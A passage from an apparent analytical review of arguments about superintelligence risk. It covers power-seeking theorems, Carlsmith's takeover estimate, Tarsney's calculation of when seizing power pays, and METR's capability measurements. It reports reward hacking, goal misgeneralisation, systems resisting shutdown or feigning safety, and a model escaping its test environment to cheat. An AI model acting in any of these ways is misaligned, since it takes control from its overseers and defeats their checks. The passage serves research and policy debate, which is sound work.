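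The speed-up never exceeds nine. An agent with intelligence *i* picks a productive hypothesis with probability *i* + (1−*i*)*q*, where *q* is the share of hypotheses that are productive. When *q* is 5%, this probability is 90.5% for the superintelligent agent and 14.5% for the ordinary one, a ratio of about 6. As *q* approaches zero, the ratio approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, which is 9.

The ceiling therefore comes from the way Luuk defines intelligence. The ordinary agent picks the best option a tenth of the time, so even an agent that always picked it would be only ten times as fast. Comparing the superintelligent agent with one whose intelligence is 0.009 raises the ceiling to 100, and no measurement establishes which figure suits a human scientist. Luuk also assumes that every test takes the same time whoever runs it. If a superintelligence could design tests ten times faster, the ceiling of 9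 would become 90. The superintelligence also cannot think of a hypothesis that isn't already on the list, because intelligence changes only which hypothesis an agent tests next. This excludes most of what Bostrom meant by a quality superintelligence.

Luuk defends the assumption about test times by arguing that a new method of experimenting needs testing too. That is true, but a laboratory has to validate a new instrument only once and can then use it thousands of times. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

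The gap between the digital and physical domains has a similar origin. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis took 9.4 units of time in the digital domain and 902 in the physical one, about 95 times as long. But Luuk had set physical tests to take 100 times as long as digital ones, so the gap mostly reflects that assumption.

To represent authorization steps, such as approval by several people, Luuk made ten important hypotheses much slower to test. In the digital domain, this made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower. Luuk concludes that such steps disproportionately constrain superintelligent agents. This is true of the relative slowdown, because a fixed delay is a larger share of a shorter total time. In absolute terms, however, the steps delayed the superintelligent agent less (about 41 units of time) than the ordinary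 agent (56), and the superintelligent agent still finished first by a wide margin. The steps also worked because the simulated agent could not forge an approval or persuade anyone to give one.

The agent's intelligence stays fixed throughout each run, so the simulation tests how fast a superintelligence could make discoveries, not how fast one could arrive. This makes it more relevant to the takeover premise than to a software intelligence explosion. A plan that needed a new pathogen or a new kind of factory would probably have to wait for experiments. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast on computers, where most AI research happens. The British bill would allow automated AI research if a human approved each important stage beforehand, which is the kind of authorization step Luuk recommends.

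### The missing measurements

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress is already accelerating by itself. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if

return to research × 6.5 × gain in research productivity per point > 1,

where 6.5 is the number of points that software gains when it becomes about 2.7 times more efficient. With a return of 1, each point has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That works out at about 9% per point, below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

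The conclusion depends on the assumed return of 1, which is disputed. If the return is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the same 9% would mean that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. If the return is 0.83, the estimate for chess, the threshold rises to about 19%.

Even without better inputs, the models can show that some inferences are invalid. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, but the growth equation shows that this doesn't follow, because ideas might get harder to find faster than the machines improve. Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion either. The models also show which numbers are worth measuring, and this is probably their main use for policy at the moment. They can't be used to predict a date, or to estimate a probability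 that deserves much confidence.

AI companies hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best test of the compute bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

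## Philosophical arguments and theorems about goals and power-seeking

Philosophers have tried to work out how much one can predict about what a very capable AI system would try to do while assuming very little about its goals. This work provides most of the theoretical support for the misalignment and power-seeking premises, as well as some of the best objections to them.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

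Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave both theses their standard form. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence in this sense is compatible in principle with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

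Some philosophers think a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, which seems to contradict the orthogonality thesis. Defining intelligence narrowly, as planning ability, avoids the conflict. Even if those philosophers are right, a system could be superb at planning without being able to recognise moral truths, and its planning ability would be the source of danger. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that intelligence and certain goals might go together in practice, even if any combination is possible.

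In 2012 Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, than one with humanlike values. The claim made sense when programmers expected to write an AI's goals by hand, but it is less clearly true of language models, whose training on human writing teaches them a lot about what people value.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means, whatever their final goals. Bostrom's candidates are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Later writers often group these together as power. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them to fuel, which almost every driver needs wherever they are going. The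 danger it describes comes from indifference rather than malice. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have nothing against people, but it could use their electricity to calculate more digits.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Whether an action raises the chances of a goal can depend on the alternative it is compared with. Buying a lottery ticket raises someone's chance of getting rich compared with doing nothing, but lowers it compared with spending the money on a good business. Whether power promotes a goal can likewise depend on what else the agent could have done.

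### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately how gaining power over people would affect those plans. A system could have all three and still fall well short of superintelligence.

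Carlsmith gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. All of them are about what happens by 2070.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
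| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He describes the numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warns that his friends and colleagues are mostly people who worry about AI, and that predictions this specific usually turn out wrong.

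Someone certain that such systems will exist by 2070 would still get only about 8% from Carlsmith's other original figures. Doubling both of his 40% figures, one for alignment and one for whether a disaster would become a takeover, would raise his total to about 21%. Fast progress in AI therefore can't settle the argument by itself, because people who agree about progress can still disagree by a large factor about those two questions.

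Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. The 40% for alignment is not higher because developers may not need such a system. It would be enough if the system never sought power in the situations it actually encountered, and training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might achieve a lot of that. The danger is that a company uses a system of doubtful safety anyway, because it is extremely profitable, because a rival is about to use one, or because the system has pretended to be safe.

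Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than the loss of the whole world. People would also have had warnings by then. He still finds the step from damage to takeover plausible because the damage would come from something working against the repair effort, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

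Carlsmith's argument doesn't need the speed premise, because he doesn't treat a sudden leap in ability as essential. It also contains no policy premise, and he explicitly leaves aside which measures would reduce the risk.

### How training could produce unintended goals

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour, not by writing a goal into it, and they get whatever system scores well. The misalignment premise is plausible partly because this process can fail in two different ways.

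Designers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an agent rewarded for having as few unwatered tomatoes as possible in view. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, which gave it a perfect score without watering any tomatoes.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Collecting keys helped the agent open chests, and it came to pursue this as a goal in its own right. When the researchers put it in an environment full of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. A better reward would not obviously have helped, because the agent was already rewarded for opening chests, which was what the designers wanted.

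Misgeneralisation is also harder to notice in advance, since an agent that collects keys to open chests behaves just like one that collects them for their own sake until keys become plentiful. A more capable system might hide a goal that its developers would want to remove, making detection harder still. But the examples of misgeneralisation come from simple programs in toy environments. They show that training can produce the wrong goal, but not that the goal would be as harmful as the superintelligence argument requires.

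### Thorstad's ladder

How bad the goal would have to be is the subject of Thorstad's main criticism. He thinks defenders of the power-seeking premise slide from a modest claim to an extreme one, and he separates three claims that they tend to run together:

- Goal Realization: several things, such as power, would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
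- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's thesis includes Goal Realization and treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of it. Thorstad replies that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Whether an agent will pursue something that is useful for one goal depends on everything else it values.

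Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a further argument, because pursuing something is a matter of degree. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks people don't attempt world domination partly because most would find it unappealing, not just because they would fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that states can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

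These examples show that the inference is invalid, but they are less reassuring about AI. The agents in them can't expect to win, and in each case other values hold the agent back. The misalignment premise is a reason to doubt that an AI would have enough of those values, so Thorstad's ladder depends mostly on misalignment, and specifically on how severe it would be. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway.

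### Would a language model make such a mistake?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad gave the same task to GPT-4o, which was by then far from the best model available, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It answered that it would not, because the purpose of a cure is to save lives and reduce suffering.

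Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had argued more generally in 2023 that language agents are easier to align reliably than agents that learn their goals entirely from rewards. With a language agent, a person states an objective in ordinary language, a language model plans how to achieve it, and software carries out the plan. Their reason is that a language agent has a good grasp of morality and of what people usually mean, so it is much less likely to exploit a badly worded request.

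This is a strong reply to Russell's story, in which the disaster comes from taking an instruction literally, but it is weaker against the misalignment premise as a whole. As the orthogonality thesis holds, a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. GPT-4o's answer shows what the model says when asked an ethical question, which may differ from what it does during a long task. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to cheat in July 2026 presumably understood the purpose of a test. The contrast between language models and reward-trained agents has also faded since 2023, because developers now train language models extensively by rewarding them for solving problems.

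Grace gives a different reason to expect small errors. A system that learned human values from vast numbers of examples might get them roughly right. Defenders of the argument often say that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face with no nose looks terrible, yet programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, and Grace suspects that leaving out the dislike of boredom is a similar mistake, made by a person trying to write down human values from memory.

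Grace's comparison works well for what a system knows about human values, but it doesn't rule out a system that learns them accurately and only pretends to share them. Grace accepts that such a system's goals could be almost anything. So the size of the error probably depends less on how well AI can learn human values than on whether training makes it adopt them.

### A theorem about keeping options open

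Some researchers have tried to support the power-seeking premise with mathematics. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019). In a simplified version, a robot first chooses whether to switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it then settles permanently in either the library or the garden. Its reward depends only on which of these three states it ends up in.

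Nobody knows which rewards the robot has, except that the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Off | Library | Garden | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six possible orders of preference, although the robot places no special value on being on. Staying on lets it reach either of two outcomes, while switching off leads to only one. With 99 rooms to choose from, staying on would be best in 99% of the orders.

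The proof pairs reward functions. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the values it gives to "off" and "library" makes staying on the best choice. Every reward function that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and the garden adds reward functions that favour staying on and have no partner that favours switching off. More generally, if the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another, then, under some further conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions.

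Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, on average, over the goals it might have. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Being off leads to only one reward, so its power is 1/2. Being on lets the agent choose the larger of two rewards, so its power is 2/3. It does not follow from this definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one position has more power than another (3/4 against 2/3), but the action that leads to it is optimal for only a third of goals, because for most goals it is a detour.

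The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it always acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about the long run. If the robot cared only about the next moment, it would compare being off with standing in the hallway, and each would be equally likely to have the higher reward.

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that agents act optimally. Their version covers any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, and many other kinds of decision-makers, provided that changing a parameter such as the goal can redirect the choice. This is useful because no real system acts optimally, but the argument still relies on counting rearrangements, which is the part Thorstad objects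 to most.

### What the count leaves out

One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is different from disempowering humanity. A robot might stay on to benefit people or save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say their results don't prove a superintelligence would seek power. Thorstad is right about the distinction, but a system that won't let its owners switch it off has already taken some power from them, whatever its goals are.

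He also thinks that if the counting argument worked, designers could easily make AI safe by giving it enough slightly different ways to do something harmless. He replaces the robot's "off" state with Dreamland, a network of ten states in which the robot does nothing but count sheep in slightly different ways. The robot can settle in any of the ten but can never leave the network. Ten of the twelve final outcomes are now in Dreamland, so Dreamland is best in 10/12 of the orders, or about 83%.

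The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would not care which sheep it counted and would treat the ten states as one. But then the number of states is weak evidence of what an agent is likely to choose, and this applies to the library and the garden too. A defender can say that the outcomes available to a working robot differ in ways relevant to real goals, while the dreams do not. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what goals real systems will have, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

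Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, so rearrangements of those values have no influence on what it does. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could in principle have had the opposite values and robbed her, but it doesn't follow that they nearly did. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making a decent person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

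Defenders of the power-seeking premise would do better to argue from training than from counting. A system that is off completes no tasks and earns no reward, so training might favour staying on more strongly than chance would. If so, the premise could be true for reasons that have little to do with the theorem. But this is an empirical claim about trained systems and would need experimental support.

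### When pursuing power is rational

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the defenders more than Thorstad does but still finds little support for their conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are selected at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose if she were perfectly rational.

Gallow first argues that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. The common claim that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power blurs this distinction. If Sia's only goal were to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources or improve her mind would make them wait longer.

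Gallow argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. Anyone who assumes that the drawbacks would hardly matter to Sia, because a superintelligence could get these things so easily, is therefore assuming something about her desires. This is correct, but it seems less important when the drawback is lost time or effort. A system that could acquire a fortune in a second while walking to the shop for milk would get the milk only slightly later.

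Gallow finds that rationality would bias an agent with random desires towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, though in a particular decision these may also keep choices open. The bias towards preserving desires would matter for alignment, because a system that resisted changes to its goals would be difficult to correct. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

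Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that they will. He was responding to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Like Gallow, he considers an agent with random goals. He treats every outcome alike in advance and rules out no goals. He assumes only that the agent prefers some outcomes to others and maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

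Tarsney compares positions by the "lotteries" (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent in each position could bring about. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the choice of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

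This gives some support to items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. An agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others as well. Free information also never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney links this to a theorem of I. J. Good, who also proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion.

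Tarsney and Gallow disagree less about survival than they seem to. Tarsney assumes that an agent that survives could get the same result as if it had been destroyed, without sacrificing anything. If the agent cares whether it is idle or dead, or has to sacrifice something to survive, the assumption fails and the outcome depends on the agent's goals.

Most real choices involve giving something up, which limits how much Tarsney's result can predict. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent would tend to prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can veto one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/9. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with 1/12. An agent that hates one outcome and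 is happy with the other nine prefers the veto, which guarantees a good result, while the boost would leave a 1/12 chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Predicting which position an agent would choose therefore requires knowing whether it is easy or hard to please.

### Why near-absolute power is different

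This difficulty does not arise for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can always choose its favourite outcome, so no other position would be better for it, whether it is easy or hard to please. Absolute power is probably impossible, but power that comes close would be nearly as attractive.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for superintelligence in particular. Give near-absolute power a value of 1 and a failed attempt to seize it a value of 0. If an agent's present situation is worth *v*, trying is worthwhile when its probability of success *p* satisfies

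*p* > *v*.

An agent with a 1% chance of success would try only if its situation were worth less than 0.01, almost as bad as failure. With a 99% chance, it would try unless it was already almost completely satisfied. A rise in *p*, the chance of success, is therefore enough to explain the switch from good behaviour to open revolt in Bostrom's takeover story, without any change in the agent's goals.

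The power-seeking premise is thus more plausible if the takeover premise is true, because a system that would succeed has much more reason to try. Someone who estimates the two premises separately, and judges power-seeking by how systems behave when they have no chance of winning, will probably put the joint probability too low. The same dependence can also support sceptics. Tarsney expects convergence to predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for absolute power and trying to get it is risky. If other AI systems and ordinary institutions keep *p* low, an agent with imperfect goals may have good reason to cooperate.

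The calculation leaves out any aversion to seizing power itself, which could stop an agent even if success were certain. Tarsney allows for such an aversion, and developers could try to train it into their systems. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power does come at least partly at the expense of others'.

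Tarsney doesn't argue that future systems will have random goals or that alignment will be difficult, so he defends only part of the power-seeking premise. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would be inclined to seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

### What the dispute means for regulation

Thorstad argues that concern about AI on the current scale should rest on a correspondingly strong argument, and that the leading arguments for power-seeking aren't strong enough. As examples of this concern, he cites the British government's 2023 summit on AI, the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received, and SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed.

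This is a fair demand to make of the American bill's permanent ban. It has less force against the British bill's core ban, which can rest on the fear of human misuse instead, and it hardly affects California's reporting rules. Like his objections to the singularity hypothesis, Thorstad's case leaves the premise unproven but doesn't show that it is unlikely.

Tarsney's result suggests limiting what AI systems can control, which neither side of the dispute has much reason to oppose. If an agent's incentive to seize power depends on its chance of success, such limits would reduce the incentive as well as the damage. They would help even if developers never learned to give a system exactly the right goals. But they would be least reliable for a system clever enough to get around them, so they don't answer the argument for banning a full superintelligence.

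## Measured AI progress and the record of forecasts

The possibility and speed premises are partly about what present methods achieve and how quickly the results improve. People can measure both, though nobody can measure a superintelligence. Researchers and companies published an unusual amount of such evidence in the autumn of 2026, and most of it points to fast progress. The best evidence is about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

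### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. The unit is the time a skilled person needs, so a two-hour task is one that takes a person two hours, however long the model takes. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the method. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of computer tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, in effect

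chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of completing a task of just under seven hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours or do every job that takes a person that long. The people METR timed were also new to each task, and someone who knew the project would often have been faster.

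Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If this faster trend continued, they would reach a working year (about 2,000 hours) in about 22 months, compared with about three and a half years at the old rate.

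This pace is good evidence for the speed premise but not for an explosion. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, slightly shorter than the new figure. The difference may mean nothing because the two estimates use different tasks, but horizons show no clear acceleration during 2026.

The horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved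 by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift equals a little over four months of progress at the current pace, which would hardly matter to a forecast of superintelligence in either two years or thirty.

A more serious limit is the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks are well specified and mostly scored automatically, and METR has found that models do worse when the work is messy or when people judge the result as a whole. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for the speed premise because choosing what to test is a large part of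 research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. By Naam's figures, an extrapolation for September gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house estimate of about 12 minutes. The in-house horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

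Some of this gap probably comes from the requests, since no model will reach 80% success at any task length if a fifth of what employees ask for is impossible or too vague. But a company full of AI researchers ought to be the best place to find long, reliable AI work, so Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat METR's chart as a forecast of ordinary work. It is a weaker reason to think that AI isn't speeding up research, because a researcher who can hand over hundreds of 12-minute jobs a day and throw away the fifth that fail may still get much more done.

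### OpenAI's pretraining record

Developers train a language model to predict text before they train it to follow instructions. This first stage is called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers need a common measure on which to base safety standards.

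*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models over time, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, under which each further gain takes more computing power than the last, would have suggested a slowdown.

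If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gave to the right continuation used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming intelligent seven times as fast, because nobody knows how much a given fall in loss adds to, say, scientific ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggested in December, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use a longer answer to think.

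The acceleration could also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the fall in loss since February should be spread over those two years as well, which gives an average of about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate. That would still be faster, but it could be explained without an intelligence explosion. If loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, after any backlog has run out, gw's explanation will be much less plausible. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

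The record supports the possibility premise under either explanation. A common reason for doubting that present methods lead to superintelligence was that pretraining had stopped producing better models, but it evidently hasn't at OpenAI.

The record is less useful as a basis for rules. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

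In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among open-weight models, capability at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as the best of those models improved overall. Ivanov doesn't assume that the same holds for the leading laboratories, but if it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Numerical estimates of how well a proposed rule would work are rare, and this one isn't very encouraging.

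### Solved problems and unfinished jobs

In October 2026 an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used for years to argue that certain problems are hard. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) says that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics.

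ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports both results, quoting the test's makers. The roughly 30-point difference shows that a benchmark measures the model together with the software around it.

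AI agents have done less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, a model that has solved nearly all of FrontierMath. Sceptics and believers can both cite the index, because the best model still fails on most projects but the top score was only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

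For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that, unlike those in most tests, are easy for people. They started from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Failures to see what was in a picture made up 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

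These weaknesses matter little in mathematics, because proofs are easy to check and a failed attempt does almost no harm. OpenAI's unreleased model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, and the other attempts could be discarded. A system trying to take over a country could not discard its failures in the same way. If a plan had 50 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success and no way to recover from a mistake, the whole plan would succeed about 22% of the time. Real plans allow some recovery, but uneven reliability is still evidence against the takeover premise for systems like today's, even though their best results support the possibility premise.

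The cause of this uneven progress is fairly well understood. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it studied, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted those fields, and reinforcement learning works best where a computer can verify the answer. In AI research, a computer can verify whether new code runs faster, but not whether an idea is worth six months of work, so benchmarks alone can't show how much AI helps with that research.

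### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most important measurement for the speed premise. METR's researchers had unusually deep access to the company's internal data, including training records and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so the public can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

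A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, calculates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The calculation first separates progress due to bigger training runs from progress due to better software, because AI speeds up only the software. If software had supplied half of all progress, it would now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

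Better software in turn needs researchers and computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that

software progress = constant × √(labour × experimental compute).

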